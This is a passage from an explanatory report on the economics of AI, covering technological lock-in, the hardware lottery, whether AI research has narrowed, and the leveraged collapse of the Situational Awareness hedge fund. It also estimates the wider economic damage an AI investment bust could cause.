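At first everyone follows their own preference, so each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead over B by one. Once A leads by three, even someone who prefers B gets 0.5 more from A, so everyone chooses A from then on. The same happens with B if it gets three ahead. With these payoffs, lock-in takes nine adopters on average. A and B start with equal chances of winning, but if the first adopter prefers A, A's chance rises to two thirds.

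Lock-in can favour the worse technology. Suppose that all adopters are alike, that technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with each adoption, and that B starts at 8 and gains 2. The first adopter chooses A, which is then worth 11 against B's 8, so everyone else chooses A as well. Each person takes the best option available, yet after ten adoptions A is worth 20, whereas B would have been worth 28 if those ten people had chosen it. A subsidy of just over 2 would have persuaded the first adopter to choose B, but the eleventh would need more than 12.

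Arthur thinks petrol cars may have beaten steam cars in this way, after gaining a small lead between 1896 and 1898. But lock-in is not inevitable. If a technology becomes more expensive as it spreads, as hydroelectric power does once the best dam sites are gone, several technologies usually share the market. They can also coexist if the gains from further adoption run out. A later version of the paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), adds that expectations can strengthen lock-in, since people prefer a technology they expect others to choose.

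AI research has many of the features that produce lock-in. A researcher who chooses transformers finds ready-made software, suitable chips and experienced colleagues, and then adds to all three for the next researcher. However, the adopters in Arthur's model choose only once, while a large AI company can pursue several approaches at once and switch between them.

### The light-water reactor

In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), Robin Cowan applied this theory to nuclear power. A reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Rival designs used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or a graphite moderator with a gas coolant.

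In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. But the US Navy had already paid for much of the development of light water reactors for its submarines, where compactness is essential and matters much more than in a power station. By the time electricity companies wanted reactors, light water had a head start, and each new order added to the experience with it. It came to dominate the market despite its reputation as an inferior design. Pressurised-water reactors, the main light-water type, still make up most of those under construction.

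The history fits Arthur's mechanism well, because an early customer with unusual needs gave one design a lead that later customers reinforced. It is weaker evidence that the world chose the wrong reactor, because nobody built the rival designs in comparable numbers, and a reactor that looks better on paper may develop faults in use.

A critical survey on FindLaw gives a stricter definition of lock-in, which requires that a better alternative exists, that people know about it, and that switching to it would not cost much. AI does not clearly meet this definition, since no known alternative matches large transformers across the same range of work. But a better approach could remain unknown because so few people are looking for one.

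AI companies also get more chances to switch than electricity companies do, because the owner of a data centre may replace its chips after about five years, while a reactor runs for decades. But software and skills carry over from one generation of chips to the next, and they may do more than the chips to keep researchers using the same approach.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker describes how a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than other ideas. Poorly suited hardware and software held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had invented most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. But ordinary processors were bad at multiplying matrices, which neural networks rely on, because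 all the data had to pass through a single channel between processor and memory. The popular programming languages of the time, LISP and Prolog, suited a rival approach that used explicit logical rules.

The solution was the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip developed to draw images for video games. In the 2000s researchers found that GPUs could also train neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

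Neural networks now have the hardware advantage, and Hooker worries about ideas that don't suit the chips they run on. Her main example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to better track how an object's parts fit together. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips. They might have failed anyway, but the poor fit made testing them more expensive.

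By a 2019 estimate, designing a new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years. A chip is worth making only if it will be used for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore design for methods that already have customers, but a new method struggles to attract customers until it runs well on some chip. Arthur's feedback applies here too, because wider adoption of a method leads to better hardware for it.

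*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the idea to generative AI, warning that specialised chips could lead developers to focus even more on transformers and neglect text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing one token at a time. The example is imperfect because text diffusion models often contain transformers and run on the same GPUs. Methods that need a different kind of chip, such as one that computes with light or imitates biological neurons, face a much greater disadvantage.

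Companies that own today's chips may also have a financial reason to prefer methods that need them. The National (2025) warns that a change of method could leave much of their equipment underused.

### Who pays for the alternative

A company that develops an alternative to the leading technology may bear all the cost and receive little of the benefit. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) uses a 2011 model of this problem by the economist Daron Acemoglu to explain why technologies become less diverse. The alternative becomes profitable only if the leading technology fails or people's needs change. By then, other inventors will probably have improved on the original work and will earn most of the profit.

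Suppose an alternative costs $3 billion to develop and there is a 20% chance the world will need it, in which case it would be worth $50 billion to society. Its expected benefit is $10 billion, so society should pay for it. But a developer who could keep only a tenth of the benefit would expect to earn $1 billion and would not start.

In Acemoglu's model, researchers with different skills or beliefs partly correct this concentration, because some work on alternatives anyway. Klinger and colleagues quote Joshua Tenenbaum, an AI researcher who hoped his work would one day succeed as backpropagation had, but thought it might take "another couple decades".

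Funding an alternative can make sense even if it harms the main approach. If the two succeed or fail independently, with probabilities p and q, then

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose the main approach has a 60% chance of success if it gets all the money, and funding an alternative with a 20% chance would cut the main approach's chance to 55%. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.45 · 0.80 = 64%, four percentage points higher than before. Funding the alternative stops helping if it cuts the main approach's chance to 50% or less, since 1 − 0.50 · 0.80 = 60%.

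The assumption of independence matters because a hedge helps only when the main approach fails. In this example, the main approach fails 45% of the time, and the alternative has to work in at least a ninth of those cases to make up for the five points lost. Suppose both approaches need affordable chips and willing investors, and there is a 20% chance of losing these. If their overall chances are still 55% and 20%, they must succeed 69% and 25% of the time when chips and investors are available. The chance that at least one works is then only about 61%, so more than two thirds of the benefit is gone.

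An alternative that is especially likely to work when learning from text fails is a better hedge than one whose chances are independent. If it succeeded in 30% of those failures, the chance of at least one approach succeeding would be 68.5%. A hedge should therefore differ from the main approach in whatever is most likely to go wrong, which a second language model from another company hardly does.

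A five-point loss may also be too pessimistic for a modest hedge. With logarithmic returns, a developer that moved a tenth of its compute to alternatives would lose about 0.46 points in the earlier ten-point example, since 10 · log₁₀(0.9) = −0.46. At 10.8 points of progress a year, that would delay it by about two weeks. If an alternative previously had a thousandth as much compute as the developer, the same transfer would increase its compute about a hundredfold. The loss could be larger if the developer also moved its best researchers, who may be harder to replace than chips.

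### Has AI research become narrower?

Evidence from published papers is mixed on whether AI research narrowed in the years before ChatGPT. Klinger and colleagues analysed the topics of AI preprints up to August 2020. By two of their three measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. In samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies was less diverse than other research on all three measures, with more work on deep learning and less on health or ethics. Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, also seemed narrow, though the estimates for single institutions were very uncertain.

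In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) found an earlier turning point. They sorted about 494,000 papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and measured how unequally research was spread among them. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose, as deep learning took off. The two studies' findings conflict for the years after 2012. One likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues used only AI journals and conferences, while Klinger and colleagues included papers that applied AI in other fields. Zhou and colleagues also found that countries tend to develop strengths in topics close to those they already specialise in, as one would expect if past investment shapes later choices.

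The shift towards language models since then is much clearer. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examined 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords, compared with 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Their share rose from less than 4% to about 19% in three years. But the conferences also grew, and papers without the keyword nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to 16,100, though some of these also use transformers.

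*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the words and technical terms in scientific papers. Computer science papers have become more alike as the field gathers around deep learning and generative AI, while the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics has hardly changed. The trend in computer science is therefore unlikely to be solely a result of scientists in all fields writing with the same chatbots.

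Khanbayov and Kurban list world models among the topics that might surge between 2026 and 2028. Their method is only a rough guide. When they tested it on earlier data, 27% of the topics it flagged went on to surge, compared with 13.5% of all topics.

The number of papers on an approach is a poor guide to its funding, because one training run can cost more than thousands of academic projects. Companies seldom publish their budgets by technical approach, so outsiders cannot measure exactly how much the alternatives receive. Still, a new laboratory working on world models would need far more than $1 billion to change the balance, since that is about 0.3% of the $344 billion that Olson cites for 2025. Large companies also study alternatives. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for example, treat a change of paradigm as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence.

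### The case for concentrating

The best-known defence of concentration is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building human knowledge into programs helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. If that pattern continues, much of the money spent on alternatives to those methods will be wasted.

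Sutton's lesson favours methods that keep improving with more compute. Transformers have done so for years, but that does not make them the last or best such method. Neural networks were themselves an unpopular alternative for decades. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said he doubted that language models were the right path, because they learn to imitate people instead of learning from their own experience.

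Concentration also lets small improvements build on each other. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. If 100 researchers each make the same method 1% more efficient, it becomes 2.7 times as efficient (1.01^100 = 2.70). If they split evenly among ten unrelated methods, each method becomes only about 10% more efficient. This is a strong reason for most researchers, though not necessarily all, to work on the same approach.

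Today's hardware is also more flexible than the lottery metaphor might suggest. GPUs were used for video games before neural networks, and they can run any method that relies mainly on multiplying matrices. The number of conference papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, grew from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025, during the boom in language models. Brookings' *The myth of the monolith* notes that most systems for self-driving cars and medical imaging use specialised models rather than general language models, although they share basic training methods. If developers moved to another kind of neural network, they could probably reuse most of their chips, and their buildings and power supplies even more easily. This flexibility has limits, as capsule networks show.

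The leading approach also keeps producing results, from mathematical proofs to working software, so any alternative has to catch up with an approach that is still improving. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI has found faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuits for chips, which could strengthen the lead of methods that use them. But AI that writes good code could also make unusual ideas easier to test. Hooker wrote that a major obstacle for new methods is the specialist software each type of chip needs, and AI may now be able to write much of it.

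Developers could also wait to look for alternatives until they need them. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, readers considered the argument that AI companies are content to scale up for now, but would all look for a new approach if scaling stopped working. Their researchers could change direction quickly, and most of their chips would still be useful. But they might lack the money if stalled progress also caused a financial crash, as Yoshua Bengio warns in a remark that Landymore quotes.

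Public funding could cover some of that search in advance. Arthur suggested that governments could pay people to explore promising but unpopular technologies, since private adopters have little reason to do so. Governments would still have to choose which alternatives to support, with little evidence of how well any would work at scale.

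## How borrowed money can ruin an investor who is right about AI

Spreading money across technical approaches protects an investor against backing the wrong one. An investor who borrows to back the right one may still be ruined, because lenders can demand more cash long before the technology pays off. This nearly destroyed Situational Awareness, a hedge fund (a private investment fund for institutions and wealthy people) whose founder had predicted the AI boom early. In July 2026 the fund lost about two thirds of its value in a month, while AI models kept improving.

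### Leverage and margin calls

Leverage is the use of borrowed money, or contracts with the same effect, to enlarge an investment. An investor with $100 who borrows another $200 can buy $300 of shares, which is leverage of three. Leaving out interest,

return on capital = leverage × return on the shares

A 10% rise in the shares therefore earns the investor 30%, and a 10% fall loses 30%. If the shares fall by a third, they are worth $200, all of which the investor owes to the lender. At leverage of four, a fall of a quarter is enough to wipe out the investor's capital. The shares may triple afterwards, but the investor no longer has any money in them.

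Well before that point, when an investor's capital becomes too small compared with the holdings, lenders make a margin call, a demand for more cash or other security. An investor who can't provide it has to sell. Suppose the lender in the example allows leverage of at most three. After a 10% fall, the shares are worth $270 and the investor's capital is $70, so leverage has risen to 3.9. To bring it back to three, the investor has to sell $60 of shares and repay that much debt. If the share price then recovers fully, the remaining $210 of shares will be worth $233. After subtracting the $140 still owed to the lender, the investor has $93, which is $7 less than at the start.

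A total return swap has the same effect without an ordinary loan. A bank typically buys the shares and pays the investor any gains and dividends. The investor pays the bank a financing fee, covers any losses, and has to provide more collateral when the price falls. Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021, used swaps with several banks, and none of them could see the total size of its bets.

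According to Moontower, an options trader's newsletter, an investor who uses leverage is claiming to be "right on timing AND path". A leveraged investor may have to sell at the bottom of a fall that an investor without debt could wait out.

### The Kelly rule

The Kelly rule gives the size of bet that makes capital grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that doubles the stake with probability p and otherwise loses it, the best stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of the investor's capital. With a 55% chance of winning, that is 10%. For any stake f, the growth rate per bet is

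g = p · ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − f)

The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 such bets. The typical result assumes exactly 55 wins.

| Stake each time | Typical result | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $146 | $165 |
| 10% (Kelly) | $165 | $270 |
| 20% | $99 | $724 |
| 30% | $20 | $1,922 |

The odds are favourable in every row, yet someone who stakes 30% typically loses four fifths of the money. One win and one loss at a 10% stake leave 99% of the capital (1.1 × 0.9), while at a 30% stake they leave 91% (1.3 × 0.7). This loss grows with the square of the stake, whereas the gain from good odds grows only in proportion to it. The average keeps rising because a few very lucky people become extremely rich. Anyone who looks only at the most successful funds will therefore see many that bet too much and were lucky.

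Moontower notes that even an investor who stakes the Kelly amount has a 50% chance of losing half their capital at some point. Many traders stake half as much, which in this example gives three quarters of the growth.

For shares, the rule is roughly

best leverage = (expected return − cost of borrowing) / volatility²

If a share has a volatility of 60% a year, an investor who expects it to beat the cost of borrowing by 36 percentage points a year should not borrow, since 0.36/0.6² gives a leverage of one. Leverage of three would make sense only if the investor expected to beat that cost by 108 points. Uncertainty about the forecast is a reason to use even less leverage.

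### The rise of Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. According to *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* (Buchwald, 2026), the essay argued that governments, businesses and investors were underestimating how quickly AI would transform the economy. Aschenbrenner expected human-level AI by 2027 and, by the end of the decade, single training clusters that would cost over $1 trillion and need more than a fifth of America's electricity.

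He had never invested professionally, but that year he started a fund of the same name with backing from the founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund gained 47% in the first half of 2025, compared with 6% for the S&P 500, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*.

The fund bought shares in companies that supply what AI physically needs, including the memory makers SK Hynix and Sandisk, the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Nebius, and the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy. It also owned part of Anthropic, which was not yet publicly traded. At the same time, The Free Press reports, it bet that AI would ruin software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit. It did this by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. A short seller loses money when the price rises.

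Varma argues in *Trading 000* that these short positions added to the fund's bet on AI, although they looked like a hedge. If investors lost confidence in AI, chip shares would fall and software shares could recover, so the fund could lose on both.

The fund did own some protection against falling chip shares. *Inside Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) lists $13.68 billion of positions at the end of March, of which $8.46 billion were put options on chip companies. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls. The total is a poor guide to how much the fund had at risk, because the $8.46 billion is the value of the shares the options covered, not what the fund paid for them, and such filings leave out short positions.

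The fund had gained 439% after fees in the six months to the end of June, according to an investor letter that the Financial Times reported and Protos' *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner’s $20B AI fund blows up* cites.

### July 2026

An index of semiconductor shares rose about 90% in the second quarter, then fell more than 20% in July, according to Notes from the Circus' *Situational Awareness*. Investors were worried about the scale of AI spending and about higher borrowing costs. The shares the fund held fell much further. Between June 30 and July 29, according to Varma, Sandisk fell 55%, Nebius and Bloom Energy each fell 46%, and CoreWeave fell 39%.

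The fund's hedges failed too. Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), drawing on the account Aschenbrenner later gave investors, reports that software and outsourcing companies the fund had bet against rose by 30% to 50%. The fund gained on its short position in Micron, which fell by about 30%, but the memory shares it owned, SK Hynix and Kioxia, fell by 55% to 65%. Its put options covered the companies that fell least.

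By July 22 the fund had lost 31% before fees. Two days later, Aschenbrenner invited investors to add money on August 1, calling the sell-off an unusually good opportunity. But Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and were betting against those shares, expecting it to have to sell. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to provide it, and those sales pushed prices down further. In a letter that Sen and Saini (2026) quote, Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability".

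The fund's $5 billion stake in Anthropic was of little help because private shares take time to sell, and talks about selling $3.5 billion of them fell through. Some lenders had contributed to the problem by offering the fund four to five times its capital, according to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*. Barclays had turned the fund away because it depended so heavily on one industry.

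Overnight on July 29–30, the investment firm Citadel agreed to take over much of the portfolio at more than 10% below market prices. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* puts the sale at about $16 billion. Early reports said Citadel had bought most or all of the fund's public shares, but Aschenbrenner later said that in the deal the fund closed every short position and sold half of the shares it owned.

In *A Story as Old as Time* (cpirrong, 2026), the finance professor Craig Pirrong explains why it helped to have a single buyer. When Archegos failed, its banks agreed to sell its holdings slowly, but one of them sold $5 billion of shares early and the others rushed to follow. Citadel, as the only buyer, had no need to sell before anyone else did. The shares the fund had held rose that day, once investors no longer feared that it would dump them.

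### Checking the figures

The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. These figures are consistent with an earlier gain of 439%, which would turn $100 into $539. A 65% loss would then leave about $189, a gain of 89% on the original $100.

An investor who joined on July 1 lost 65% and would need a gain of 186% to recover. Some earlier investors also did worse than the fund's return for the year. The trading firm Jane Street said that July left its stake flat on the year, though still worth more than it had paid (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). It may have added money after prices had risen.

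Reports of the fund's size and leverage vary widely. The lowest estimate of its size comes from *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, The Wall Street Journal, 2026).

| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Assets before the fall | Well over $20 billion | Zuckerman and colleagues |
| Assets before the fall | About $40 billion | Freedom Bunker, based on the November letter |
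| Assets before the fall | $45 billion | CNBC, in Notes from the Circus |
| Borrowing | $3–4 for each dollar of capital | The Wall Street Journal, in Roytburg |
| Positions at the start of July | 1.6 times capital in shares owned, 1 times capital in short positions | The November letter, in Mint |

The fund reportedly had about $10 billion left after losing 67% in July. If investors neither added nor withdrew much money, it must have started the month with about $30 billion.

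The highest leverage figures are hard to believe for the fund as a whole. At a leverage of four, which means borrowing $3 for each dollar of capital, a 39% fall would have wiped out the fund's capital unless it had sold most of its shares early. The November figures fit the 67% loss better, but they come from the person responsible for the loss.

Differing dates may explain part of the conflict, because leverage rises as capital shrinks, even if a fund adds no positions. On the November figures, a fund with $100 of capital would have started July with $160 of shares and $100 of short positions, or 2.6 times its capital in total. If the shares then fell by 20% and the short positions did not move, its capital would drop to $68 and its positions would total $228, or 3.4 times capital. The fund reported a loss close to that size for July 22.

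The US Securities and Exchange Commission has since subpoenaed banks for information about the fund's trading, according to *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026). Such an inquiry does not mean that anyone broke the law.

### Right about the technology, wrong about the price

AI capability did not stall in July, and METR's time horizon was still doubling every few months in November. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* points out that companies are building the chips, data centres and power supplies Aschenbrenner predicted. His forecast of human-level AI by 2027 is still open. The sell-off and the 439% gain before it are very weak evidence about AI progress, because both depended on what other investors would pay for a few shares.

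Leverage explains only part of the loss. Aschenbrenner wrote in November that July "should have been a 50%+ drawdown", so by his own estimate the fund would have lost at least half its value even if he had managed it properly. The shares also did not recover for long. By late November Kioxia was down 80%, and Sandisk had fallen from $292 to under $80. Someone who bought Sandisk at its peak without borrowing would have lost almost three quarters of the money, though someone who bought it at $11, near the start of its rise, would still have had a large gain. The July sale may even have spared the fund further losses on the shares it sold.

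Borrowing made the fund's loss larger and took away its choice of when to sell. It also nearly left the fund without the capital it needed to profit if its forecasts came true. One fund's record is not enough to tell whether its earlier gains came from skill or luck, especially since the Kelly table shows how well a few lucky investors can do even when they bet too much.

After the sale, the fund owned its remaining public holdings outright, according to Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’*. In September it bought about $315 million of call options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, in this case far above the market price. These can multiply in value if the shares soar. The fund can lose only what it paid for them, so a fall in the shares cannot trigger a margin call. But options expire, so the fund still has to be right about timing. Aschenbrenner expects it to borrow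 again eventually, though less than before, according to Sen's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3*.

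## What happens to the economy if investors are disappointed

Situational Awareness's losses in July 2026 fell mostly on its own investors. If investors everywhere stopped expecting large profits from AI, it would also hurt people and businesses that had never chosen to bet on it, including pension savers, construction workers and companies that needed loans. This could happen even if AI kept improving.

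### From lower expected profits to lower output

Share prices can fall a long way while profits are still rising. By the earlier formula, investors who require a 10% return will pay 25 times a company's yearly profit if they expect profits to grow by 6% a year forever, but only about 17 times if they expect 4%. That change in expectations alone cuts the company's value by a third. Nobody can predict what would lower investors' expectations, or when. The IMF expects such a fall to hurt lenders too. In its October stability report, quoted in The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026), it warned of a correction in AI-linked shares and credit, "which now account for a large share of both markets".

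Borrowing would make the fall steeper. In July the Bank of England reported that hedge funds' borrowing against shares had grown by about 40% in a year, and that their holdings had become more concentrated in sectors such as semiconductors. Small investors have been buying leveraged exchange-traded funds, which have to sell when prices drop. For every $100 investors put in, a fund with leverage of two holds $200 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund has $180 of shares and $80 of capital, so it must sell $20 of shares that day to bring leverage back to two. Leveraged share funds in America hold only about $200 billion, compared with $15 trillion in ordinary ones, so they could worsen a crash but are unlikely to cause one.

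Companies would then cancel data centres that they had not yet signed contracts for. American output would directly fall by less than the cut in spending, because much of the money goes on imported chips. If the four largest builders halved the $740 billion they may spend this year, they would spend $370 billion less. If chips account for 56% of that, as in the earlier estimate for a data centre, and America imports all of them, domestic spending would fall by about $163 billion, or roughly 0.5% of American output.

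Chip exporters would bear much of the remaining loss. South Korea's economy grew at a 7.5% rate in the first quarter of 2026, about four times the IMF's forecast, largely because of its chip and AI hardware exports, according to SAN's *Will AI drive a global boom or a bust?* (2026). World trade grew 8.3% between 2023 and 2025 but would have grown only 4.6% without AI goods, the IMF's chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, said in *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026).

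Estimates of losses on data-centre debt are largely conjecture, because no downturn has yet shown what the buildings would sell for. Suppose lenders provide $80 million for a $100 million data centre. If the tenant fails and the next one pays 40% less rent, the building is worth about $60 million. The owners lose their entire $20 million and the lenders lose about $20 million. Most AI debt so far lasts more than ten years and has paid for buildings instead of chips, according to the Bank of England, so lenders share the risk that the buildings become outdated. Lenders' losses would also depend on leases and guarantees whose terms outsiders often cannot see.

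Economists have much better evidence on household spending, because share prices have risen and fallen many times. People typically cut their spending by a few cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. Pringle (2025) reports an Oxford Economics estimate that American households' shares, including those they own through funds, are worth about 250% of a year's disposable income, up from 180% in 2000. A 26% fall would cost them 65% of a year's income, compared with 47% in 2000. Richer households, which account for almost half of consumer spending, would bear most of the loss.

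Tighter credit could spread the damage to companies that have nothing to do with AI. Lenders who have lost money often charge other borrowers more, or stop lending to them. A company that refinances a $10 million loan at an interest rate 3.5 percentage points higher pays another $350,000 a year, and may cancel a new factory or shop. Credit has tightened after many crashes. It is uncertain how much it would tighten after an AI crash, because AI companies only recently began to borrow heavily.

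### How much output and wealth could be lost

The published estimates assume different shocks. Staff at the Bank of England modelled a correction that begins in the United States and spreads to Britain. In the IMF's October scenario, disappointment over productivity or profits makes AI investment fall sharply. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the IMF, estimated in 2025 what another crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost. The Catalan newspaper Ara reports her estimate for American households, and India Weekly reports the rest. The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark* and Econbrowser's *What If?* discuss a similar crash.

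| Estimate | Assumed shock | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, companies pay 3.5 points more than governments do to borrow than before, and the dollar weakens | British output 2.2 percentage points lower |
| IMF | AI investment falls sharply and asset prices drop steeply | By 2028, world output 1.1% lower and American output 1.8% lower |
| Gopinath | Shares fall as far as in the dot-com crash | American households lose over $20 trillion, and growth falls by up to 2 points |
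| The Economist | Shares fall as far as in the dot-com crash | American households' net worth falls by 8%, and they cut spending by 1.6% of GDP |
| Econbrowser | Household shares and funds worth $51 trillion fall by 26% | American households lose about $13 trillion |

The Bank's 45% fall is severe but has a precedent, since the S&P 500 fell by 49% between 2000 and 2002. AI companies now make up about half of that index. If the other half fell by 20%, AI shares would have to fall by 70% to bring the whole index down by 45%. The Bank attributes about half of the damage to British output to more expensive credit (1.1 percentage points) and 36% to falling shares (0.8 percentage points). Owning few AI companies therefore gives Britain only limited protection. In the Bank's analysis, American and British government bond markets kept working throughout. The Bank says the consequences could have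 been more serious if those markets had come under pressure.

Britain loses more in this scenario than America does in the IMF's, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the assumed shock. The IMF's scenario would take roughly half a percentage point a year off world growth, which the IMF otherwise expects to reach 3.4% in 2027. Petya Koeva Brooks, the deputy head of its research department, told Reuters that even this was unlikely to cause a global recession.

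The estimates of American losses differ mainly in how much wealth would disappear. American households had a net worth of about $170 trillion in mid-2025, so The Economist's 8% is about $14 trillion, close to Econbrowser's figure. Gopinath's $20 trillion would require a 39% fall in the $51 trillion of shares and funds that households own, or a count that includes other assets. The estimates are much closer on how much people would cut spending for each dollar lost. A spending cut of 1.6% of GDP is about 3.5 cents per dollar, and Gopinath's two points of growth are about 3 cents.

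Gopinath's estimate that foreigners would lose over $15 trillion, about 20% of the rest of the world's GDP, is harder to accept. The Economist puts their holdings of American shares at $18 trillion, so those shares would have to fall by more than 80% to cause a loss that large. Her figure presumably includes losses on other assets.

### The share falls of autumn 2026

Markets have already had a mild test. On October 13, the day the IMF issued its warnings, South Korea's main share index fell by as much as 7% before closing 5.5% lower, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The Nasdaq then had trillion-dollar falls on October 30 and in one week of November. Nvidia led the November swings, and hedge funds made them larger by reducing their borrowing, according to Morningstar.

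Even so, major indexes fell by only about 4% to 6% over three months, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. That is reassuring evidence that the market can absorb sudden selling. But the drop was about a tenth of the one in the Bank's scenario, and too small and recent to show how households or weak borrowers would cope with a long slump.

In its November report, the Bank described how a larger shock could spread. Investors who lost money on shares might sell government bonds to raise cash or repay loans. Bond prices would fall, and governments would have to pay more to borrow just as their tax revenue was shrinking.

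### Who lost in earlier busts, and what remained

Two earlier building booms left infrastructure that people kept using after the original investors had lost their money. The second boom overlapped with the crash in internet shares.

| Bust | Who lost | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1845–1850 | Shareholders, as railway shares fell by about two thirds | A network of about 6,000 miles, up from 2,000 in 1843 |
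| Internet shares, 2000–2002 | Shareholders, as the Nasdaq Composite fell by 78% and did not regain its peak until 2015 | Software, skilled staff and a few strong companies such as Amazon |
| Telecoms after 2000 | Shareholders, bondholders, and suppliers that had lent to their customers | Fibre-optic cable that new owners bought cheaply |

Like today's long leases, shares in the railway boom of the 1840s committed people to future payments. Investors paid a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments, which the companies demanded as they built. Many shareholders had to keep paying long after share prices had fallen. Those payments drained money from the rest of the economy and, along with bad harvests and the cost of importing grain, contributed to the financial crisis of 1847.

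The telecom bust hurt lenders more than the dot-com bust did because telecom companies had borrowed more. WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in American history at the time. Global Crossing, which had owed about $12 billion, sold a majority stake for $250 million. Internet companies had mostly raised money by selling shares, so they had less debt to default on when they failed. The American recession of 2001 lasted only eight months.

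Chips would lose value much faster than railway track or fibre did. Engineers made old fibre more useful by putting better equipment at each end, which sent more data through the same glass. But an old chip earns less as newer chips improve. If rents fell as fast as in the earlier example, a chip that sat idle for five years could then earn only about 14% of its original rent.

AI chips might lose value more slowly after a bust, because chipmakers would have less money to develop better ones. The Bank of England also notes that older chips are still in demand, which suggests they stay useful longer than some investors fear. But that demand comes partly from today's shortage, which a bust would end.

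Buildings and power supplies, about 44% of the cost in the earlier estimate, are more like railway track. New owners could put better chips in a data centre if it had enough power and cooling, and factories or homes could use the electricity if the grid could deliver it. An AI bust would therefore leave something useful behind, but probably a smaller share of what investors had paid for than the railway and telecom busts left.

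### Strong companies and growing debt

The best reason to expect limited damage is that the largest builders are profitable. Alphabet or Microsoft, for example, could cut construction and repay lenders with income from its other businesses. Global Crossing had no comparable income. The Bank of England judges that a fall in share prices alone would be unlikely to threaten British financial stability directly.

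British banks also passed tests with worse conditions than the Bank's AI scenario. The 2025 test included a 5% fall in British output and a doubling of unemployment, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. A bank can lose a lot of money in such a test and still have enough capital to keep lending.

But the Bank said in July that AI companies' debts were growing fast, after their modest size at the start of the year had helped to contain the risk. Hyperscalers sold more bonds in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In December 2025 analysts expected them to spend less than $600 billion on capital assets in 2028, but by July 2026 the forecast had passed $1 trillion. Morgan Stanley estimates that debt could supply more than half of the outside money that data centres need between 2026 and 2028. Morningstar reports that AI companies, including chipmakers and data-centre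 operators, are borrowing more than the British government.

Bondholders can lose money even if every borrower keeps paying. Suppose a ten-year bond pays 5% a year and investors begin to demand 8.5%, the same rise as in the Bank's scenario. The bond's price falls by about 23%. An insurer that holds the bond for all ten years still gets its money back, but a fund may have to sell at the lower price if its investors want to withdraw their money.

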